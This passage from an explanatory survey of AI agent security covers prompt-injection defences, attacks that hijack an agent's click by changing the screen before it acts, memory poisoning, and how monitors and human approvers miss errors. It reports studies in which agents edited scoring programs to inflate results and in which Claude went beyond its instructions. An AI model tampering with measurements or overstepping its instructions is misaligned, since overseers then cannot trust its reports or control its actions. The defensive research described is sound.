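Before the first step, the agent has done nothing, so it has violated neither property. If the first t steps satisfy both properties, the next step starts from a reachable state. Generation integrity holds in every reachable state, so untrusted content affects the chosen action only as the small program allows. Grounding integrity also holds there, so either the commands operate on the intended object or the software rejects them and does nothing. The first t + 1 steps therefore satisfy both properties, and by induction every later step does too.

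Both properties hold for all possible untrusted content, so an attacker gains nothing by watching each step and rewriting the page in response.

The researchers also prove that in an unprotected system, an attacker who can dictate the outcome of each step can produce any sequence of actions that the system makes possible. Control over every step is a strong assumption. The fake moderator's notice controlled one click, and it failed in one run of five.

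The induction is short, but its premises are harder to establish. Masking mostly secures the first equality in grounding integrity, because the grounding model cannot respond to an advertisement it never receives. Attackers keep a little influence because they still choose the length of their text, which affects the tags and the page layout.

The second equality depends on the grounding model's accuracy, which the researchers assume. If the model mislocates a field without any attack, the review can still land in Title, because Title accepts text and passes the check in step 5. Attackers cannot easily control such an error, so it is less dangerous than a planted one, but it still gives the product the wrong name.

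### What the tests measured

The researchers tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, with 100 tasks each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran every task five times with each of three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 55.12% | 141 seconds |
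| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 13.17% | 408 seconds |

The average loss was small, but results varied widely. With Gemini, Secure-CUA completed more tasks than the ordinary agent on all four sites, leading by 20.4 percentage points on the administration pages. With Claude Opus 5, it fell behind by as much as 13.4 points on one site. The researchers suggest that dividing the work among several models leaves the planner less to process, which may help most on crowded pages.

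The comparison with CaMeL-NOVA is somewhat uneven because CaMeL-NOVA had to write its plan in one attempt, using the older GPT-5, while Secure-CUA could adjust after every step. But the ability to adjust is a large part of what the new design offers, so much of the gap probably reflects a real advantage.

None of Secure-CUA's 6,000 runs included an attack. They tested whether the system could still do ordinary work. The researchers argue that the design rules out attacks like the moderator's notice, so the evidence for its security is the proof, which applies only if the software matches it. A browser extension that has to mask a constantly changing page could easily contain mistakes, and attackers would be the most likely to find them.

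### Who decides what is trusted?

The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand, with 18 entries for the forum, 24 for the shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for the administration pages. One rule marks the text of every forum comment as untrusted. If the shop added a box for customers' questions and no rule covered it, the planner could receive strangers' text as part of the trusted page. An instruction in that box could then change the agent's action without contradicting the proof, which applies only when the labels are correct.

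Labelling more content as untrusted is safer but slows the agent down. The shop's rules label product names, pictures and descriptions as untrusted, so the planner must query the perception model to identify products. With Gemini, Secure-CUA made an average of 23 such queries per task on GitLab. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that automatic labelling could replace the hand-written rules. This would make the design practical on more sites, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the labeller performed.

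Like Biba's integrity levels, the labels do not show whether content is true. Secure-CUA trusts the developer of each application, so a dishonest shop could put a false label on its own button and the agent would press it.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsed answer can still be wrong. If a false price label leads the agent to order the $80 kettle, generation integrity and grounding integrity both still hold.

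Some tasks do not need grounding. In an example from Jia and colleagues, adding an extension to the code editor VS Code takes at least four steps on the screen but only one with a suitable tool. The tool call names the extension, so the agent has no button to find. They judged that tools would speed up 250 of their 361 tasks. For the other 111, no available tool was faster than using the screen.

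Robots usually have no such alternative, because they have to find physical objects by sensing them. Choudhary and colleagues suggest extending their approach to robots, but someone would first have to determine which parts of a robot's surroundings an attacker controls. The code of a web page can mark where a customer's review begins and ends, but a camera image of a kitchen has no such markings, so software would have to recognise a hostile printed patch before masking it.

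## What goes wrong when an agent acts on an old observation?

Just before Secure-CUA clicks, it checks that the screen still matches the one its planner used. It needs this check because a model takes several seconds to choose an action, and the page may change in the meantime. Suppose the kettle buyer has a $50 limit and correctly reads a price of $48. While the model is deciding, the shop raises the price to $80. Without the check, the agent clicks the button it meant to click, and the user pays $80.

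Suppose an agent reads a price correctly and clicks accurately, but the price changes before it clicks. Separate tests of the agent's perception and actuation would find no fault in either. Security researchers call the interval between observing a state and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Because perception integrity concerns the state an agent acts on, an observation has to remain true until the action takes effect, which a sharper screenshot cannot guarantee.

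### An old problem with file names

Programmers had this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger studied flaws in Unix that arise when a name comes to refer to a different object between one use and the next.

In a typical case, a program has more authority than the user who runs it. The program calls the function access to check whether the user may open report.txt, and the check succeeds. Before the program opens the file, the user replaces report.txt with a link to a file of passwords, so the program opens the password file instead. The program is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, although it did check the user's permission first.

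Dean and Hu (2004) proved in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that no portable, deterministic solution to the race exists unless the operating system offers programs different functions, so they proposed a probabilistic defence. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, described an attack that defeated this defence with very high probability. They also broke a stronger, randomised version and concluded that privileged Unix programs must never use `access`.

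Two other remedies have lasted better. A program can open the file once and do everything else through that open file, so changing the name no longer matters. Or the system can combine the check and the use in a single operation, leaving an attacker no interval to exploit.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, carry the idea over to agents that use web browsers. They write s_c for the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u for the state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

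s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The page can therefore change without causing harm, as long as the action still refers to the same thing. In the kettle example, "buy at the displayed price" referred to $48 at the time of the check but $80 at the time of the purchase.

### How long is the gap?

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small, and a faster model would shorten the gap, but a computer can draw a new window in tens of milliseconds, so the screen can change before the agent acts.

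Screens also change when nobody is attacking. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that 17.4% of an agent's steps on 100 OSWorld tasks were stale, meaning the action was valid when the agent chose it but a change on the screen had since made it invalid. Their system, NightWatch, cut this to 8.3%. The agent's success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, so most stale actions on this benchmark probably wasted time without ruining the task. However, OSWorld's screens are fairly static, and its tasks involve no real money.

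Agents that call tools have the same gap between checking something and using it, for instance between validating a configuration file and loading it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to study this gap. They combined rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state, and merging the check and the use into one tool, which reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

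### Checking the pixels before the click

Xu's attacker has a program running in the user's desktop session, perhaps through a malicious application or browser extension. One second after the agent takes a screenshot, the program changes what will receive the agent's click. Xu tried three kinds of change on three models and counted how often the attack captured the click.

| Change during the gap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
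|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window appears over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| An invisible element covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had positioned the hidden window where Claude usually clicked. Qwen clicked slightly lower and missed it, so Qwen's zero is not evidence that it detected the window. An attacker who knew which model the user had could move the window to where that model usually clicks.

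Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the remaining pixels have changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. The check takes less than a tenth of a second.

With Claude as the agent, the check stopped all 180 trials of the two visible attacks. Half of those trials used a small banner or a dialog box, which had captured no clicks even without the check, so the other 90 are stronger evidence. The check stopped only one of the 45 trials with the invisible element, and it did so because of an unrelated animation. The attack left the pixels unchanged, so the two screenshots were otherwise the same.

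Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 harmless trials on a quiet desktop, but busy web pages are harder. Su and colleagues rebuilt the check and tried it on 49 tasks with live dashboards, rotating pictures and games. The agent's success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% because comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Success varied by about four points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a second model also did slightly worse with the check.

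NightWatch is designed to make that distinction. A small model monitors the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target is still there. Ordinary code then decides whether to interrupt the agent's reasoning or cancel its click. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated in the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have hit an orange square. With NightWatch, the agent completed 44.2% of the tasks on busy pages. Su and colleagues designed it for screens that change on their own and did not test it against an attacker. A model that receives only pixels would presumably miss an invisible element too.

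### Ten browser agents and a shorter gap

An attacker who controls a page the agent visits does not need a program on the user's computer. Jiang and colleagues built nine pages and tested ten open-source agents on them and on five real sites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. The pages changed in three ways while the agents were deciding what to do.

| Kind of change | Example | Agents that failed |
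|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears over the link | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes select a link by its identity in the page's code instead of by its coordinates. If the link moves, the action follows it, and if the link disappears, the action usually fails. This is like using an open file handle instead of a file name. It did not protect against the change in the ticket's price, because the "buy" button was still the right button.

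The researchers' defence is a monitor that uses the browser's own notifications to record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is deciding. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested this on one agent, a sample application from OpenAI. Without the monitor, all 14 cases caused a failure, even with a written warning to be careful about page updates. With the monitor, none of the cases caused a failure in ten runs each.

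That result shows that the agent stopped acting on old observations, but not that it finished its tasks. For example, cancelling an expired password does not log the user in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary advertisements will also trigger the monitor, but do not report how often. Because the monitor examines the page's code as well as its appearance, it might detect Xu's invisible element, but they did not test that attack.

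A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the action. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds. An attacker who schedules one change within that range can hit the gap with a probability of at most

0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%

In practice the attack did worse, succeeding in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change always came at the same moment and in 3 of 1,000 when the moment was random. That is a small risk for one user, but the owner of a page that thousands of agents visit could still expect a few successes, which may be enough to make the attack worthwhile if each one is a payment.

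### Updating the action or cancelling it

Restarting the model's reasoning when the screen changes can make matters worse, because it takes several more seconds, during which the screen may keep changing. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) showed this with an agent that had to click a balloon drifting across a screen. At 2 pixels per second, the agent hit the balloon in all 100 trials when it kept its original click, but missed every time when it restarted its reasoning whenever the balloon moved. At 4 pixels per second, both methods always missed. When software replaced the coordinates with the balloon's latest position just before the click, the agent hit it in all 100 trials at both speeds, even though the model's reasoning was no faster.

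This repair works because clicking the balloon was still the right decision and only the coordinates were old. In another of the paper's tests, a trading signal changed from buy to sell while the agent was deciding, so updating the coordinates could not correct its order to buy. The kettle purchase is like the trading case, because software that updated the price from $48 to $80 and went ahead would have current information and still break the user's limit.

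### Orders that fail when the price has changed

The stronger remedy is to send the expected state along with the action, so that the action fails if the actual state is different. Suppose the shop's database gives each product record a version number that goes up with every edit. The agent read version 17, which listed a price of $48. It could send an order with no conditions, an order valid only for version 17, or an order valid only if the total is at most $50.

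| Change before the order arrives | Plain order | Version 17 only | Total at most $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises to $80 | User pays $80 | Refused | Refused |
| The price rises to $49 | User pays $49 | Refused | User pays $49 |
| The shop corrects a spelling mistake | User pays $48 | Refused | User pays $48 |
| The shop substitutes a smaller kettle at $48 | Smaller kettle | Refused | Smaller kettle |

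The version number protects against every edit to the record, even those the user would not mind. The spending condition lets harmless changes through but protects only against the problem somebody thought to write down.

For either to work, the shop has to make the comparison and place the order in one indivisible operation. Otherwise the price could change between the two steps. A filter on the user's side, such as COBRA's, is not enough by itself. If the agent copied $48 into the order from an old page, the filter would approve the order because $48 is below the limit, and a shop that ignored the order's price field would charge $80.

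Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured these trade-offs in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they forced a change between a separate check and the write that followed it, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.2% of trials with the separate check. Shortening the gap between check and write therefore protects well against chance changes but poorly against someone who can control the timing.

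Tying the write to a version number prevented every unsafe write in the forced trials but also blocked 80% of the harmless changes. Tying it to written conditions blocked no harmless changes and prevented every unsafe write that the conditions covered. It did not prevent any of the five hazards that the researchers had deliberately left out of the conditions, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The version number did not prevent that deletion either, because the new reference to the file was stored in a different table and the file's own record had not changed.

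The software around the model should keep the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models miscopied the number and the wrong number occasionally matched the new version of the record. After a refusal, models that learned only that the version had changed, and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the refusal named the failed condition and gave the current value. All of these were small open models, so stronger ones may behave better.

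Browsers offer nothing similar for clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the identity of the button. The browser would then click only if the condition still held. This would close the remaining 0.13-second gap for changes on the page. It would not detect a price that had changed only in the shop's database, so the shop would still need to accept conditional orders.

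A refusal also does not undo anything the agent has already done. If a hotel's price changes after the agent has bought the flight for a trip, refusing the hotel booking leaves the user with a flight but no hotel. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not cancel a booking or retract an email. *Atomix* (2026) presents a system that holds back the effects of tool calls until they can safely become permanent, and tries to reverse them if a later step fails.

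Robots can rarely make an action conditional on whether an observation still holds. A database can reject an outdated order, but a car will still move if its picture of the road is outdated. Its designers have to keep the time between observation and action short and have the car keep sensing as it moves.

### False observations that last for weeks

Many agents keep notes between sessions, which can stretch the gap between observation and action from seconds to weeks or months. An agent might save a supplier's account number in March and use it in June. Taking a new screenshot then might not help, because the page that showed the number may be gone.

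Attackers can exploit this by planting false information or hidden instructions in something the agent will save, a technique security researchers call memory poisoning. The text may do nothing in the session when the agent reads it. In Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for such attacks, one untrusted tool call plants the text and a request in a later session activates it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents searched their stored notes without a defence, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with Kimi K2.5, 20% with GPT-5.4, 10% with GLM-5 and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

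PerMIT, their own design, extends the separation of planning from reading to stored memory. Every stored item has a label that records where it came from:

| Label | Origin | Can the planner read it? |
|---|---|---|
| T | The user typed it | Yes |
| U | A web page, file or tool supplied it | No |
| C | The user confirmed this exact text | Yes |
| PC | The planner wrote it | Yes |
| CC | Enough other users confirmed it | Yes |

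A summary of untrusted notes is still labelled U, so an attacker's text does not gain trust when a model rewrites it. No program can change an item's label. When the user confirms an item, PerMIT makes a new copy labelled C and leaves the original unchanged.

In the researchers' example, an agent searches the web for a dentist, and one result contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. PerMIT stores the page as U. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister. The work then proceeds as follows:

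1. The planner asks a separate reading model to find the number. It receives only a reference to the result, not the text.
2. The planner calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the reference as the message.
3. PerMIT displays the exact text behind the reference, along with its source, and asks for confirmation.
4. If the text is the planted instruction, the user rejects it and no email goes out. If it is the dentist's number, she accepts, and PerMIT stores a C copy that the agent may use again with the email tool.

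A language model can make the decision in step 3 instead of the user.

### What the proof guarantees

PerMIT's central theorem, which its designers call Action Integrity, covers "sensitive" tools, such as the one that sends email. Whenever the agent calls a sensitive tool *t*, every argument *v* of the call satisfies

v ∈ Typed or (v, t) ∈ Endorsed

Typed is the set of values the user has typed, and Endorsed is the set of value-tool pairs the user has confirmed. The match must be exact to the character. The theorem holds for any attack on the stored content, regardless of how the planner behaves or how long the agent runs.

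The proof is another induction. At the start the agent has called nothing, so the statement is true. At each later step, an argument can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it, confirmed it earlier for that tool, or confirms it now. The user must confirm every reference to hidden text. The researchers checked the single-user proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved the results about sharing memory among users by hand, without checking them in Lean.

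Under a second theorem, the planner behaves identically in two runs if they start alike, receive the same typed input and random numbers, and display the same things at the confirmation step, even if the hidden contents of memory differ completely. Poisoned notes can therefore influence the agent only through what PerMIT displays.

Both theorems assume that PerMIT labels items correctly, never alters a stored item and displays text faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends its use with that tool. In the Trojan Hippo tests, no attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions, but those models rejected 3% to 34% of legitimate requests, depending on which models ran the agent and made the decisions. The researchers have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to fool the deciding model. Even when PerMIT accepted every request, attacks succeeded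 at most 10% of the time, so keeping the text away from the planner seems to provide much of the protection.

### After the user has said yes

The pair (v, t) contains only a value and a tool. It has no date, purpose, position in the call or connection to the other arguments. Jiang, Bai and colleagues state these limits, which matter most for old observations.

Suppose the user confirms a plumber's account number for the payment tool in March. In June the agent can pay that account again without asking, even if the plumber has since closed it or the user has learned that the plumber is a fraud. The agent can also combine approved values in ways that nobody approved. If the user has confirmed Ann's account, Bob's account, $50 and $5,000 for the payment tool, the theorem allows the agent to pay Ann $5,000 when the user owed her $50.

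Confirmation also makes a value readable to the planner. The planner can then pass it to tools that PerMIT does not treat as sensitive, such as a web search, without another confirmation. A phone number that the user approved for one email could end up in a search engine's records. An optional stricter rule checks those tools too.

The PerMIT paper compares its design with TMA-NM, another memory design, in which each authorisation works once and covers one specific action. TMA-NM would stop the June payment until the user approved it afresh, but it would also ask about every routine payment. The paper lists expiry dates for a user's own confirmations as a possible extension, which its proofs don't cover. An expiry date would limit how long a bad approval lasts, but an account that closed the day after the user confirmed it would stay on the approved list until that date. Catching that would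 require a separate condition on the payment, such as a check by the bank that the account is open and still belongs to the plumber.

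## Can a safety monitor or a human approver catch the error?

A bank can refuse a payment to a closed account because it keeps its own record of which accounts are open. Many checkers of autonomous agents have no records of their own. If a second program reviews the kettle-buying agent's orders against the $50 limit but takes the price from the same web page, both will accept an $80 kettle falsely labeled $45. Chen and colleagues note that the way an agent observes its software determines what it can verify. The same is true of anything that checks the agent, whether a braking system, an AI model or a person with an "Approve" button.

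### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, control engineers developed the Simplex architecture so that a machine could run complicated software without depending on it for safety. A complex controller runs the machine in normal operation, while a simple one, which engineers can analyse fully, does little except keep it safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller just before the machine reaches a point where that controller could no longer keep it safe. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with running several copies of one program, which protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake that all the copies share.

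Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 15 metres per second and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres

so the module has to switch by the time the wall is 15 metres away. The car then stops in time however badly the complex controller was driving, provided the distance is right. If the estimated distance is five metres too long, the switch comes when the wall is really ten metres away, and the car hits it at about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h). The simple controller brakes perfectly but too late.

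Simplex therefore protects against bad decisions but not against a bad estimate of the state, so the drone recovery system by Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues discards the sensor giving false readings before its second controller takes over.

### Leaving room for measurement error

A safety filter works continuously instead of waiting for an emergency. It takes the command that the ordinary controller has chosen and replaces it with the nearest command that meets a safety condition. Engineers write the condition with a function h, called a control barrier function, which is zero or more when the machine is safe. In its simplest form, the condition is

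rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The machine may approach the limit quickly while h is large, but it has to slow down as h shrinks, and h can never fall below zero.

The filter needs the true state to calculate h. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lets it use an estimate instead, provided the estimate's error has a known limit. The method tightens the condition so that the chosen command is safe for every state within that limit of the estimate.

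Take a robot that must stop 1 metre from a wall, with a range reading that may be off by 0.3 metres. Here h is the distance minus 1, and it falls at the robot's speed v. With a perfect reading, the filter would allow any speed up to γ(distance − 1). With the allowance for error, the limit becomes

v ≤ γ(reading − 1 − 0.3)

If γ is 0.5 per second and the reading is 3 metres, the speed limit drops from 1 metre per second to 0.85. The robot now comes to rest at a reading of 1.3 metres.

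| Error in the reading | True distance at rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m too short | 1.6 m | Safe, but stops early |
| None | 1.3 m | Safe |
| 0.3 m too long | 1.0 m | Safe, exactly at the limit |
| 0.5 m too long | 0.8 m | Too close |
| 1.3 m too long | 0 m | Touches the wall |

The fourth row shows what happens when an attacker adds half a metre to the reading. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover errors larger than the assumed one, and the filter raises no alarm because a false reading of 1.3 metres is identical to a correct one. Each additional centimetre of false distance brings the robot a centimetre closer to the wall.

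Engineers could assume a larger error, but the robot would then stop further away even when there was no attack. To allow for an error of 1.3 metres in either direction, it would have to stop at a reading of 2.3 metres, when the wall might be 3.6 metres away. Some machines cannot work with a large margin. A balancing robot has to keep moving to stay upright, and if the possible error is large enough, no command is safe for every state it might be in. Dean and colleagues describe a practical version that, in such cases, lets the filter break the condition at a heavy penalty. This keeps the controller running but gives up the strict guarantee.

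The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the tilt reading, the standard filter let the Segway leave the safe range, while the filter that allowed for measurement error kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. In that second test, the largest error with the new filter was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it allowed for, but the Segway stayed safe because the filter's safety condition is conservative.

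For a camera, the error limit depends on how many of the model's training images came from states close to the current one. This is a reasonable way to estimate errors that occur without an attack, but it gives no limit on the error from an image that an attacker has altered, which may resemble nothing in the training set.

### A second program to look for obstacles

Bansal and colleagues applied the Simplex idea to perception. They reviewed four fatal crashes involving automated driving that had public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

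Their design leaves the main driving software unchanged and adds a second program with an easier task, which is to detect whether something solid is in the way. The program does not need to identify the object, because the car must avoid a sofa as well as a cyclist. It uses a geometric method called Depth Clustering, which follows the lidar's laser points outward along the road. On flat ground, a line between neighbouring points is nearly level. Where the slope changes by more than ten degrees, the program marks the start of an obstacle.

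The geometry is simple enough for the researchers to prove how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at each distance. Nobody can yet verify a large neural network this way. The rest of the safety layer compares the program's results with the main software's, and applies the brakes if the main software has missed an obstacle that the car might hit before it could stop.

From the proven detection distance D, the researchers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle:

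v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking rate and L is the computing delay. In their simulation, the program could reliably detect the back of a saloon car at about 21 metres. With their assumed delay of 0.01 seconds, this gives a limit of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. Their timings for the safety layer reached nearly 0.05 seconds in the worst case, but that would lower the limit only to about 17.4 metres per second.

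Two experiments support the design. The first used lidar recordings from 16 clear-weather drives by the self-driving car company Waymo. According to an automatic test, the program detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the program splitting one vehicle into pieces, which left no real misses. In the second, a simulated car approached a stopped vehicle while the researchers deleted that vehicle from the main software's output. Below the speed limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the first moment, but above it there were more collisions.

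The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and braking is the only response. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze can cut the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so the safe speed would fall sharply in bad weather. The guarantee also excludes anything closer than the point where the lowest laser beam meets the road, which was 6.7 metres from the main lidar in the Waymo data. The woman under Cruise's robotaxi would have been inside that gap, although extra sensors mounted low on the car could cover it.

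The second program is independent of the main software, but both use the same lidar, and the researchers explicitly exclude lidar spoofing. The roadside lasers that Sato and colleagues used would remove lidar points that both programs need. If lasers instead created a false wall, the second program would brake for it even if the main software correctly ignored it.

### What does the approver see?

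A person can use common sense and outside knowledge that a braking program lacks, but only if they receive the right information. Designers of electronic signatures have a principle called "what you see is what you sign", which means that the text a person reads before approving something must match what the signature authorises and be in a form they can understand.

An ordinary computer cannot guarantee that approvers see the instruction they are signing if malicious software controls the screen, as Bybit's signers discovered. The usual remedy is a trusted display, such as the one on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key to a cryptocurrency account. The wallet receives the instruction, shows the recipient and amount on its own screen, and signs only when the owner presses a button on the device. Malicious software on the computer can still send the wallet a false instruction,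 but it cannot make the wallet show one instruction and sign another. This protection fails if the instruction is too complicated for the screen and the owner has to approve a string of code.

Approval prompts in AI agents often don't follow this principle. If the kettle buyer's agent writes its own prompt, the user may see "Buy one kettle for $45?", which repeats the false label, and agree. A prompt that ordinary software builds from the shop's final order would show $80. PerMIT follows the principle by displaying the exact stored text instead of a model's description of it.

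The agent should not decide when to ask the user for approval. Jones and colleagues found that misleading content can cause an agent to treat a risky action as harmless, so it never asks. Ordinary software can instead apply a fixed rule, such as asking before every payment.

Even a perfect display shows only what the command contains. If a false invoice gives a thief's account number as the plumber's, a trusted device will display that number accurately. The user can catch the fraud only by comparing the displayed number with one from another source, such as an old bank statement or a phone call to the plumber.

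### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

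These prompts showed the dangerous command clearly and accurately, so a trusted display would have made no difference. The testers were using a test environment, and people might be more careful with their own projects. But figures from real use also suggest limited scrutiny. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most are presumably harmless, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

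Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them probably just prefer a different approach and aren't worried about safety. Still, the rejections suggest that people pay more attention to an occasional decision about a whole task than to the fiftieth decision about a single command.

Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to an AI classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The company published these results when it made the classifier the default in place of prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The gap is too large for that interest to explain, but the test measured only errors in which the command itself looks dangerous.

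### A checker that cannot see the evidence

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot talk the classifier into approving a command, and hostile text in those files and pages cannot reach the classifier.

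This prevents two programs from reading the same false data, but leaves the classifier with few facts. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identity or made it up. It can block the command because the user never named that job, but it cannot find out whose job it is.

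In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed about nine (17%). It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

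Later changes gave the classifier information about the environment that comes from the code repositories themselves rather than from the agent's account of them. Before the agent sends code to an online repository, the software now checks whether that repository is public or private. Before the agent runs a command that could discard work, the software checks whether any work is unsaved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to the added information about the environment.

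### When the agent can change its own score

An agent can also produce false readings itself by altering the measurements that people use to judge its work, which researchers call measurement tampering. This is a failure of actuation, because the agent changes something it should leave alone, and also a failure of perception, because whoever relies on the measurements is misled.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying measurement tampering. The simplest contains short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. The shine and hardness of the vault's contents and a printed description are used to measure whether the diamond is still there. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains in the vault and other code overwrites the shine reading and the description.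 All three measurements then indicate a diamond. Under Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, three sensors are enough to expose one false reading, but the code in this program affects all three measurements.

The researchers tested whether a language model that had learned to predict the measurements could also be used to detect when they were false. They gave it some simple examples without tampering, but no correct answers for the harder ones. Their detection methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. They constructed the tampering themselves because they expected the problem to arise in more capable models.

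In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve the test scores of three machine-learning systems, including one that predicts credit risk. The agents could edit the program that calculated each score. Nobody told them to cheat, but they edited this program in half of the runs, and the reported scores were often higher than the true ones. When the researchers calculated the scores with a copy of the program that the agents couldn't edit, no tampering succeeded, though a typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

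Both models were small and open, and the count includes any edit to the scoring program, whatever its purpose. The rate is therefore weak evidence about stronger agents, but the remedy works however often agents make such edits. It was not sufficient by itself, though. A scripted attacker that could no longer alter the scoring program could still read the test answers during training, so even the unaltered program would give an inflated score. The researchers had to block access to the answers as well.

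Errors are more serious in self-improving agents because these agents rewrite the software around their own model and pass the changes on to later versions. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give an example in which two added lines of code replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. They used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of five agent systems. The model flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes, depending on the system. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, some changes it flagged in the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent.

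The true rates could be higher or lower than those percentages because the auditor makes mistakes. In tests with known answers, it found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits written to resemble tampering. If a round contained ten such edits and the errors were unrelated, the auditor would wrongly flag at least one about half the time. Ordinary edits may look less suspicious than the test edits, so false alarms may be less common.

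The auditor compared the code before and after each change, so it could find the two lines that wrote a perfect score. Anyone who read only the final scores would have seen a saved score that looked normal.

### Which kinds of independence help?

If two checkers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same false page, the second adds nothing. For the $80 kettle with the false $45 label, the results would be:

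| Second checker | What it receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A different AI model | The same page, showing $45 | Approves |
| A person | The agent's summary, saying $45 | Approves |
| A classifier | The user's request and an item number | Cannot check the price |
| A person | The shop's order total of $80, on a trusted display | Refuses, if paying attention |

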